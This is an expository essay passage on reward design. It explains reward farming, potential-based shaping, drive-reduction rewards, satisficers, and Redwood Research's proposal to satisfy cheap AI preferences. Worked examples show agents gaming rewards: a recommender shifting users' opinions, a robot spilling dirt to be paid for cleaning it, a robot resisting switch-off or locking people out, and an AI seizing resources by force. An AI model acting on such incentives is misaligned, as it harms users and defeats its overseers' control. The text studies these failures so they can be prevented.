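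The lack of records makes the Indian cobra story poor evidence for anything, although someone there may have bred cobras. The Hanoi episode is usable as limited evidence.

### Tracing the path from choice to reward

The inequality requires numbers that a designer often lacks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs only a diagram of what causes what, called a *causal influence diagram*. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second.

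They say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its choice would matter through X alone. To check this, imagine that X took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the agent's actual decision stayed in place everywhere else. If U is the utility and U(X_d) the utility in this imagined case, the incentive exists when

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, where E means the expected value given what the agent knows when it decides. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to X and on from X to the utility. The theorem covers a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as one.

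Their main example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, if it finds that emotional users are easier to predict, it might show users posts that stir them up, creating the kind of user it is good at serving.

For the cleaning robot, X is the dirt at the next step. The robot's choice affects the dirt, and under an event reward the dirt determines whether the robot can earn points for cleaning. The choice can therefore affect the reward through the dirt, so the designer should next compare c with γr.

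A state reward for a clean floor has the same path, though, because the robot's choice affects the dirt and the dirt affects the reward. The only difference is that this robot gains from less dirt. The definition uses ≠, so it covers both cases, and the diagram alone cannot distinguish a robot with an incentive to make dirt from one with an incentive to remove it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not give the relative strength of incentives, and that the designer must already know the causal relationships. Even when there is a path, there may be no incentive, since an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another. Everitt and colleagues make this point in their work on reward tampering, where they write that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that it is present.

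The test is therefore most useful when it finds no path. A designer can try to break the path in either half. Keeping the robot away from anything it could spill breaks the first half. For the recommender, Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose breaking the second half by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then does not increase the system's reward, but the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. The model must not learn from users whose opinions the system has already shifted, so they suggest training the model to predict how each post would perform if it were the only one the user saw.

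A system can still create needs by accident. A robot might shake the dirt out of its brush onto the floor because this is the quickest way to empty it, and then get paid for sweeping the dirt up. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention. A control incentive concerns whether an optimal agent would gain or lose by controlling something, whereas intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Removing the payment would stop a robot that spills dirt to get paid, but this robot would carry on. Its owner would have to penalise spilling or give it a better way to empty the brush.

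### "If someone asks, help"

Many goals for assistants are conditional, such as "if someone asks, help." Such a goal can give an agent a reason to make people ask, depending on how the designer turns it into a score. The table compares two ways of scoring such a goal.

| What happens | Points for each act of help | Penalty for each unanswered request |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody asks and gets help | 1 | 0 |
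| Somebody asks and gets no help | 0 | −1 |

Once a request exists, helping is worth one point more than not helping under either rule. Two agents, one trained on each rule, would therefore treat every request alike, and a tester who only sent them requests could not tell them apart. But the first agent's total is always higher by the number of requests, because the first rule adds a point each time somebody asks.

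The spilling inequality therefore applies to an agent on the first rule. Such an agent might prompt a request by leaving a step out of its instructions, so that the user has to come back. If doing this loses it 0.2, it gains overall whenever γ is above 0.2. An agent on the second rule can never get more than zero from a request, so causing one brings it only a loss and perhaps a failure.

Other wordings can bring the incentive back. Suppose the owner scores the agent by the share of requests it answers. An agent that has answered three of four requests can raise its score from 75 to 90 percent by prompting six easy requests and answering them all.

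Philosophers have described reasons that work like the second rule. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Johann Frick's work for the idea that an interest provides reasons only if somebody actually has it. For example, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but the fact that they would keep a promise is no reason to make one.

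### Removing the people who have the need

The second rule has the opposite fault. An agent that loses points for unanswered requests can avoid the penalty by preventing requests as well as by answering them.

Suppose one request arrives at every step and the agent loses 0.1 points for the effort of answering it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, answering every request forever loses it 0.1/0.01 = 10 points. If disconnecting the telephone loses it only 3 points, it will disconnect the telephone. An agent that earned a point for each answer would keep the telephone connected, since every call would leave it 0.9 points better off. A conditional goal such as "whenever someone asks, they get help" doesn't prevent the disconnection, because it is also satisfied when nobody can ask.

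An agent penalised for unanswered calls could avoid the penalty by disconnecting the telephone, which would leave the callers with their problems. A designer might penalise unmet needs instead, but the agent could then reduce the penalty by getting rid of the people who have those needs. For example, a hospital that lost points for each patient in pain could improve its score by discharging those patients.

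The agent could also change the needs themselves. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that one can bring the world and somebody's preferences into line by changing either the world or the preferences. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, one can give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. People who say that actions should satisfy preferences usually mean changing the world, but a score that measures only the match does not distinguish between the two.

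### Parfit's drug

Philosophers found the same structure when they asked what makes a person's life go well. One answer is that a life goes better the more of the person's desires are fulfilled. A theory of this kind is *summative* if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with stronger desires counting for more in either direction, and then adds the numbers up.

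Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, tests such theories by imagining that he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire itself nor the injections would be pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if you did not satisfy it within an hour. This would be no cause for concern, because he would give you ample supplies for the rest of your life. You would otherwise spend your days as you do now.

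Most people would refuse to let Parfit addict them, and would regret the addiction if he went ahead. But their reasons are fairly weak, such as the nuisance of carrying supplies, while the desire each morning is very strong. Suppose each fulfilled morning desire counts for 10 and each day's regret for −1. Every day of addiction then adds 9 to the total, so a summative theory implies that Parfit has done you a favour, which he finds implausible. In the robot's terms, r is 10 and c is 1, and creating the addiction corresponds to making a spill so that it can be cleaned up.

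One repair would be to ignore desires that people would rather not have. Parfit rejects it because somebody in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, and would also rather not have that desire. The repaired theory would imply that pain cannot be bad for them.

His own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed your preference for a life without the addiction, so they do not count again. He adds that summing also favours an endless life that is barely worth living over fifty superb years, since small daily amounts eventually add up to more than any finite total. For the same reason, a robot that never discounts prefers any wage to any prize.

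Global preferences work in this example because the addict keeps regretting the drug. They may work less well against someone who can also change those preferences. Parfit allows that a person might be glad of whichever evening they chose, at a party or at home with *King Lear*, and says the better evening is the one they would be much gladder to have chosen. By that rule, a drug that also made people passionately glad to be addicted might count as a benefit.

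### Is a satisfied new desire worth anything?

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference. He calls this view *antifrustrationism* and writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

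On Fehige's view, shown in the second column of the table, a satisfied preference and a preference that nobody has both score zero, and a frustrated preference scores below zero. Parfit's morning injections therefore add nothing, while the regret still counts against them, so the offer is a bad one. This verdict does not depend on what the addict thinks of their life as a whole, so the offer would be no better if the drug also made them glad of that life.

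On this scale, no life can score above zero. If somebody has eighty wonderful years and once misses a train, their satisfied preferences add nothing to their score and the missed train lowers it below zero, so it would have been better for them never to have existed. By the same reasoning, an empty world is better than any world in which one person is disappointed once. Most people find this very hard to believe.

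A defender can reply that the view does not recommend getting rid of anybody, because people who exist generally want to go on living and killing them would frustrate that preference. The reply is weaker for people who do not yet exist, because preventing their birth frustrates no preference of theirs. Existing people do want children, but an agent that only counted frustrations would have to weigh those wishes against every disappointment of every descendant, of whom there could be a great many.

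Another way out is to deny Fehige's underlying assumption that only preferences make a world good or bad. Fehige and Wessels (1998) admit in *Preferences*, the collection that includes his essay, that some consider their belief that welfare is all about preferences unsound and old-fashioned. Someone who thinks enjoyment or friendship is good in itself can agree that satisfying a manufactured craving has no value and still think the eighty years were worth having.

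A designer can likewise accept Fehige's view of manufactured needs without accepting the rest, by rewarding the agent only for meeting needs it did not cause. The agent would then have no reason to spill or to empty the building, but somebody would have to keep track of which needs it had caused.

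## Writing a reward that cannot be farmed

A designer can penalize the robot whenever dirt comes back, by just enough to cancel the reward for removing it again, instead of tracking which dirt the robot caused. After several agents had learned to collect bonuses for progress without ever reaching their goals, researchers worked out how large this penalty has to be.

### Bonuses for getting closer

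In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

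*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar failure in a soccer-playing robot. Its designers, David Andre and Astro Teller, rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Klassen simplifies the bicycle problem to a row of places with the goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the last move, into the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. A round trip therefore gains 1 point, so without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal, however large the reward for reaching it.

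Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a bonus on two small navigation tasks. Their agent earned a bonus when it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including the turns. At γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever was worth about 2 points, the same order of magnitude as the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. Other agents received the same information about distance but also lost points for moving away. On the easier task, they ended up reaching the goal 97 percent of the time.

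### A bonus that cancels out

Ng and colleagues' solution starts with a *potential function*, Φ, which gives each state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus for the change in score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus may change the best policy.

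To prove that the bonus is safe, add it up over a whole run, discounting as usual. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains, and after *n* steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every plan gets the same bonus, so their ranking does not change. This holds even when events are random, because the sum cancels for every possible sequence of them.

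Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a common learning method, an agent receiving the bonus learns exactly as if it received no bonus but began with Φ added to its estimates of how much each state is worth. The bonus therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's first guesses, which experience then corrects.

For the cleaning robot, let Φ be −1 when the room is dirty and 0 when it is clean. Cleaning then earns γ × 0 − (−1) = 1 point, and spilling earns γ × (−1) − 0 = −γ. A robot that cleans once and waits has a return of 1. A robot that alternates between cleaning and spilling for ever gets

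1 − γ² + γ² − γ⁴ + γ⁴ − … = 1

This agrees with the spilling inequality, under which a spill is worthwhile when the loss from it is less than γr. Here r is 1 and the loss is exactly γ, so spilling leaves the robot no better or worse off. Any further loss, such as a little battery charge, makes finishing better than farming.

But the robot can also get 1 point by doing nothing. Each step of waiting in the dirt earns γ × (−1) − (−1) = 1 − γ, and the discounted total for waiting forever is 1. If cleaning uses more battery than waiting, the robot leaves the dirt alone. The designer still needs a separate reward for a clean room, because the bonus is the same whether the robot cleans or waits.

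For the same reason, the bonus cannot repair a reward that already encourages farming. Suppose the designer adds it to an event reward of 1 point per cleaning. At γ = 0.9, the bonus raises the return from cleaning once from 1 point to 2, and the return from the endless cycle from about 5.3 to 6.3. By the theorem, the best policy stays the same, so the agent still does best by spilling.

### What "no other form is safe" means

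Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues state in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the second half of the theorem assumes no knowledge of how the environment works. A designer who has that knowledge can use other bonuses. For example, if the robot cannot make a mess and no dust falls, it can clean the room only once, so a bonus of half a point for cleaning is harmless. Installing a tap that the robot can turn on would make the same bonus dangerous, because the robot could then make messes to clean up.

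Designers often know which actions to encourage but have no score for states. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a version of the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. The agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on because it found a cycle of moves that earned bonuses. They had a second learning process turn the same advice to move right or down into a potential function during training. This agent learned faster than one that received no advice.

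That method depends on a later extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the same extension to improve its potential function throughout training. For each state's score to cancel, the agent must still lose as much on leaving a state as it received on arriving there.

### Paying for a reduction in need

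Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, arrived at a similar reward from biology. An animal has to keep quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar near ideal levels. They define its *drive*, D, as a measure of how far its present condition is from those levels, so D is zero when every need is met. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

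reward = D(before) − D(after)

Food therefore earns more when the animal is hungry, and eating far too much earns less than nothing.

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, so together these come to −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the other terms in the same way gives

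return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Drive cannot fall below zero, so the return can never exceed D₀, the agent's starting drive. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) proves that this limit holds for any policy and any episode length, even if the agent has an action that resets its needs directly. His agents start with three needs at 0.5 each, and drive is the sum of their squares, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 from relieving them. This limit does not guarantee that an agent will learn its task, and many of Metoyer's agents did not.

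If a dirty room has a drive of 1 and a clean room a drive of 0, cleaning earns 1 point and spilling loses 1. Cleaning once gives a return of 1. The endless cycle gives

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.53 at γ = 0.9. Waiting in the dirt earns nothing. This reward therefore favours finishing without any help from battery costs.

It looks like the potential-based bonus with Φ = −D, except that γ is missing, and the missing γ accounts for the difference. Rearranging the formula shows that

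D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is the potential-based bonus, which has no effect on the best policy. The rest is a penalty at every step for whatever need remains. So a drive-reduction reward is a state reward in another form. Keramati and Gutkin prove the corresponding result for animals, showing that the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted total of later drives.

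The result requires discounting. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears, and the return depends only on the drive at the beginning and the end. A robot could then spill and clean all day without losing anything, provided it finished with a clean room. Even at γ = 0.99, the robot loses at most 0.01 points by making a spill and cleaning it up at the next step, so a small benefit from another source could make the spill worthwhile.

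An extra reward for each success could easily be that benefit. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed amount, T, to the reward for eating it, whatever the animal's needs. In their simulation, an agent with access to such food keeps eating past its ideal level. If the robot's designer adds T to the reward for each cleaning, the robot gains by spilling whenever γ(1 + T) is greater than 1. A T of just over 0.11 is enough at γ = 0.9, and just over 0.01 is enough at γ = 0.99.

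### Seven rewards for the same room

The table gives the returns of five plans at γ = 0.9 in a room where no dust falls. The robot starts in a dirty room and can clean it in one step. The prize is 1 point for stopping in a clean room, and the charge is 1 point for each step that ends with the room dirty while the robot is on.

| Reward | Clean, then stop | Clean, then wait | Clean and spill for ever | Stop in the dirt | Wait in the dirt |
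|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per cleaning | 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point for the first cleaning only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge per dirty step | 0 | 0 | −4.7 | 0 | −10 |
| Prize for finishing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point per clean step | 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential-based bonus alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive reduction | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward for every cleaning makes farming the best plan, but each of the others has a weakness.

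**Rewarding each target only once** works when the designer can recognise a target that has already earned its reward. For example, a game can keep a list of the coins a player has collected. Dirt can't be tracked this way, so a robot can tip out yesterday's dust and be rewarded again for collecting it. The French administrators in Hanoi paid only once for each rat tail, but a tail from a rat bred for the bounty looked like any other. They could have avoided paying for bred rats only by listing the city's rats in advance. This rule also gives the robot no reason to keep the room clean after its first reward.

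*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. Suppose a robot at γ = 0.99 is 5 steps from a prize of 10 for cleaning a room, which is worth about 9.5 now. The designer adds a single bonus of 2 for inspecting the attic, 10 steps away. Going there first delays the prize until step 25, but the bonus and the delayed prize are together worth about 9.6, so the robot takes the detour. The owner waits 20 steps longer for a clean room, even though the robot collects the bonus only once.

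**Penalizing each step until the job is done** gives the robot a reason to hurry, but also to quit. In the table, stopping while the room is dirty ties with cleaning only because cleaning takes a single step. In a larger room that takes 20 steps to clean, a robot that loses 0.1 points a step at γ = 0.99 would lose about 1.8 points by doing the job and nothing by switching itself off. The designer would have to set a penalty of more than 1.8 points for stopping early. If the robot is penalized for other people's unmet needs, it can also end the penalty by removing the people.

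**A prize for finishing** is the only reward in the table that makes cleaning and then stopping the single best plan. It has to be larger than any wage the robot could earn by carrying on, and the robot must not be able to collect it twice. It is also hard to learn from, because an agent receives nothing until it happens to succeed. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's harder task, the agent had to find the one gap in a line of lava. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal eventually succeeded 76 percent of the time, and in most of their late failures they ran out of time without finding the gap. Adding a potential-based bonus for the length of the shortest safe path raised the success rate to 93 percent.

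Progress bonuses are therefore useful if they cancel. In the cleaning robot's room, adding the potential-based bonus to the prize makes cleaning and then stopping worth 1.9 and every other plan worth 1. For an owner who wants the room clean and the robot off, this combination is probably the best of the simple choices.

**A state reward** prevents farming but gives the robot a reason to guard the clean room indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, it would give up almost 100 points to stop someone from switching it off. It would also gain by locking out anyone with muddy shoes.

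Under the drive-reduction reward, a robot in a clean room has no more points to earn, so it loses nothing by being switched off. It also gains nothing by quitting early, because stopping while dirt remains earns the same as leaving that dirt there forever. The reward therefore suits an owner who wants a clean room and does not mind whether the robot stays on, at least while no new dirt arrives.

### The last state of a run

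The potential-based bonus cancels completely only if the final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero when a run stops after *n* steps. Otherwise the agent keeps that term, which can depend on what it did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting potential of 0, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first state and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it chooses the second, which is worse, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

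Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of a run's final state to zero, even if the run ends only because time is up and the same state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other runs. Suppose a designer gives holding a brush a potential of 5, as a hint, and the shift lasts 50 steps. Without the correction, a robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gains about 3 points by ending the shift with the brush in its hand, whether or not it has swept anything.

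The correction can have odd effects during learning. If every ordinary state has a negative potential, entering any terminal state raises the potential to zero and earns a bonus, even when the terminal state is a disaster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is still never the best plan, since the bonuses over a whole run come to the same total either way, but an agent has to learn this. Early in training, agents that could see a seven-by-seven area died in 53 percent of episodes with a bonus based on straight-line distance, compared with 23 percent without one. Part of the increase probably came from using straight-line distance, since the straight line can lead across the lava. With a bonus based on the shortest safe path, the figure was 29 percent.

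The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view on the easier task, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path bonus got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 agents without a bonus learned it. They suspected that the problem was the small bonus for standing still, which the cleaning robot also receives while it waits in the dirt. Raising all the potentials turned this bonus into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

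Some engineers leave γ out of the bonus because training goes better without it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this for a running robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, and accepted giving up the strict guarantee. Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ to the reward at every step, as in the drive-reduction reward. This does little harm if a high potential means that the job is done, but if it means only that the agent is close to finishing, the agent earns a small reward at each step for staying close.

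### Dirt that arrives by itself

Dust doesn't change the total of the potential-based bonus, which cancels out however the room got dirty. Under the drive-reduction reward, the robot loses 1 point when dust settles and regains it by cleaning one step later. Because the later point is discounted, the robot loses a little each time, though the ceiling still holds.

Suppose dust settles on a clean floor with probability 0.5 at each step. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays on and cleans up promptly has a return of about 0.69, while one that cleans once and switches itself off has a return of 1. The owner of a dusty workshop would therefore find the robot off and the floor dirty every morning. Removing the robot's access to its own switch solves this, and so does penalizing it for dust that settles after it stops.

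A robot that has to stay on would benefit from preventing dust, such as by putting down a doormat. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal in a similar position. It learned to start warming itself when a cue signalled that an injection of alcohol would soon lower its temperature.

The designer might penalize the robot only for its own spills, thinking it unfair to penalize it for dust it did not cause. This removes the ceiling on the robot's return, because each speck of dust becomes a chance to earn a point with no offsetting penalty. In the dusty workshop, the return rises from 0.69 to about 3.8. If opening a window makes dust settle at every step the robot waits, the return rises to about 5.3, so although the robot would never spill anything, it would have a good reason to open the window.

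## What a goal that can be satisfied does and does not prevent

Under a drive-reduction reward, the robot can never collect more reward than its starting drive, however many windows it opens, so it gains nothing by farming reward. This ceiling alone does not make the robot stop, or keep it from wanting more than one broom and one room. Those depend on two further properties, and people often fail to distinguish the three when they say that a goal can be satisfied.

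The value of a goal has a *ceiling* if it can never exceed some number. It *levels off at modest resources* if, beyond a small amount of money, energy or material, more adds little or nothing. The pursuit *ends* if, after some point, nothing the agent does can affect how well it has done. A goal can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Goal | Ceiling | Levels off at modest resources | Ends |
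|---|---|---|---|
| Clear as large a share as possible of the galaxy's dust | Yes | No | No |
| Give a pot plant a litre of water every day, for ever | No | Yes | No |
| Collect as much gold as possible before noon | No | No | Yes |

The share of dust can't exceed 100 percent, but an agent would need a fleet of spacecraft to reach even 1 percent, and new dust keeps forming. If the gardener earns a point a day without discounting, the total grows without limit, but a second litre of water on the same day adds nothing. Until noon, the gold collector can always use another shovel.

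A satiable goal levels off somewhere, but perhaps only after the agent has used up a solar system.

### Why a ceiling does not stop the checking

Suppose a robot's goal is to clean a room, with success worth 1 and failure 0, so the value can't exceed 1. The robot has cleaned the room and is 99 percent sure that it succeeded. Another inspection would find and fix nine out of ten remaining mistakes, raising the probability of success to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The inspection after that would add 0.0009, and the next 0.00009. The robot makes two inspections and stops if each one also subtracts 0.0005 from the value, but it never stops if inspections subtract nothing.

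The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose makers try to tame it by asking for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. In a passage quoted by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he writes that a sensible agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because its only evidence is perceptual and perception can mislead. The AI would therefore go on making paperclips in case it had miscounted, and might build an enormous computer to think about obscure ways it could have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the same argument for an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

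The argument assumes that the agent has no other use for its time. People stop checking that they have locked the door because they want to get to work, but an agent with a single goal has no such reason to stop, so its designer has to deduct points for each check. How well this penalty works depends on how fast the remaining risk falls. When each inspection removes nine-tenths of the risk, even a penalty of one trillionth of a point stops the robot after ten inspections. Guarding may reduce the risk more slowly. Suppose that *n* guards leave a 0.01/*n* chance that somebody ruins the room. The robot then hires 10 guards if the penalty is 0.0001 points per guard, and 100,000 if it is one trillionth of a point.

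If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* illustrates the worry about guarding with a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still spend energy on making extra sure of the colour, and on defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. This lasting-state goal gives the agent something to protect for as long as the car exists.

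A deadline stops further checking more reliably than a penalty on effort does. If the goal is for the room to be clean at six o'clock, nothing the robot does afterwards can change the result, so further checking has no value. Before six, though, the robot will still use every inspection and guard that takes little enough effort.

Bostrom also considered telling the agent to stop once it is, say, 95 percent likely to have succeeded. This threshold stops the agent from chasing the last fraction of a percent, but he objected that the agent might reach 95 percent in a way that a person would not find sensible.

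### Needs that come back

Hunger is quickly satisfied. One dinner is very valuable, but a third on the same evening would leave the eater worse off. The need returns the next day, however, so an agent with such a need has a reason to secure its future supply.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point a day for its daily meal, discounts by γ = 0.999 per day, and faces a 0.1 percent chance each day of losing its food supply for good. Its meals are worth about 500 points in total. A fence that halves the daily risk raises this to about 667. The agent would therefore give up as much as 167 meals' worth of points for the fence, although no single meal gets any better, and it might then want a second field as further protection.

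A recurring need gives an agent a permanent task only as long as nobody can stop the need from recurring. If a cheap pill ended hunger for good, an agent that only wants not to be hungry would take it and no longer need the field that feeds it. An agent that enjoys dinner would refuse the pill.

### Settling for enough

Another way to prevent endless checking is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that looks for an option that is good enough and takes it instead of maximising. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. Once it is 90 percent sure of having built ten paperclips, its expected value is 9, which meets its target, so it has no need to build more or count them again.

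Armstrong's objection is that such an agent, if it can rewrite itself, has a very easy way of reaching its target, which is to become a maximiser. Writing U for the value and E for its expectation,

E(U, if a maximiser is at work) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer is at work)

because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes does not. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach the target, then turning into a maximiser and letting it carry out the plan would reach the target too, with less trouble.

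A satisficer that already has a good enough plan may be indifferent to rewriting itself as a maximiser. A reader's comment on the post describes a satisficer that has a reason to do it. Sally is a game show contestant whose target is an expected total of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, so her expected total would be 9. Rewriting herself is therefore the only option that meets her target.

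Other readers pointed out that Sally could choose a whole plan at the start, including the refusal, and stay as she was. That answers the example, but it means she behaves like a maximiser anyway.

A second dispute in the comments is over whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number counted in each outcome. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million paperclips and otherwise makes none. Its expected output is 10, so an agent that only needs an expected value of 9 would accept it. An agent that counts no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome would value the machine at nine millionths and prefer nine certain paperclips. The second agent sounds more sensible, but it still maximises up to a ceiling, so it keeps counting its nine paperclips to make sure of them. The first agent does stop, but its definition does not determine which of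 the many acceptable options it takes, and some of those are terrible.

*Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends Armstrong's point. A lazy person who saw an easy way to create a harder-working mind might hand over all their work to it, and a lazy AI would have no objection to building one, or to curing its own laziness if that were easy enough. A companion page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, argues that the underlying reason is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. Developers could penalise an AI for excessive effort in training, but the page predicts that this would be a superficial fix that would not last as the AI became more capable.

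Armstrong shows that becoming a maximiser is permissible for a satisficer, so it is unsafe to assume that "it will stop at 9". The claim about simple and stable minds is a prediction about training. It deserves less confidence because it rests on a general lesson drawn from past research, not on an experiment.

### One insatiable preference among many

An AI will probably want more than one thing. People don't stockpile oxygen once they have enough, but they also want to improve the world, and most would keep doing so for as long as it was easy. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that a satiable preference and an insatiable one add up to an insatiable one. An AI with many preferences would have a use for all the resources in the universe if just one of them never levelled off, or if it had one goal it could never be certain of having achieved.

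The sum is correct, but it leaves out risk. Suppose an AI's satiable preferences are worth 100 points to it and its owners already satisfy them. It also gains a billionth of a point from every tonne of steel, without limit. If it can take steel without risk, it takes all of it. But suppose it has to seize the steel by force and loses everything if it fails. With a billion tonnes in reach, success would bring its total to 101 points, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. With a trillion tonnes in reach, success would bring its total to 1,100 points, and a chance of just over 9 percent is enough. The AI's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the amount of steel it could get has changed.

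If Anyone Builds It adds that even a satisfiable AI could be disastrous, because satisfying it might take a whole solar system. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival, or use up the Earth first simply because it starts there. People have endangered both species of chimpanzee without malice, because they want land and wood and can take the chimpanzees' land while keeping their own. An AI that didn't care about people would likewise need some reason to leave them their share.

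### Paying for what is cheap

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts that training will probably leave AI systems with some preferences that nobody intended, and asks which of them developers could simply satisfy. For example, if an AI wants a high score for its work, developers could compute a training update with the highest reward and never deploy the updated model, which would take few resources. If developers refuse to satisfy such a preference, they may needlessly turn an AI that would have cooperated into an adversary.

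Redwood uses hunger as a comparison. A hungry person can still be good as long as there is food, but hunger is not a moral motive, and people who have to steal to eat often will. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls the food, but hunger makes it less helpful when it is out of the trainer's sight or has found a spilled bag of food. Redwood thinks AI safety research resembles the second situation, because people often cannot check the work, and an AI that badly wants a good score has a reason to make poor work look good.

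Satisfying the preference gives the AI less to gain by overthrowing its developers and something to lose if they catch it trying. Its other motives, such as a wish to be helpful, may then influence its behavior more. Redwood also hopes that an AI would more readily reveal its unintended preferences if it were rewarded for doing so, and that keeping promises of such rewards would build trust with later systems. It adds that people may owe the AI this treatment.

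To find out how much to pay, developers would take a typical task and decide on a neutral outcome for an AI that they catch misbehaving, such as no payment. They would then vary a guaranteed payment, S, until the AI was roughly indifferent between

- receiving S for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for good work; and
- a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.

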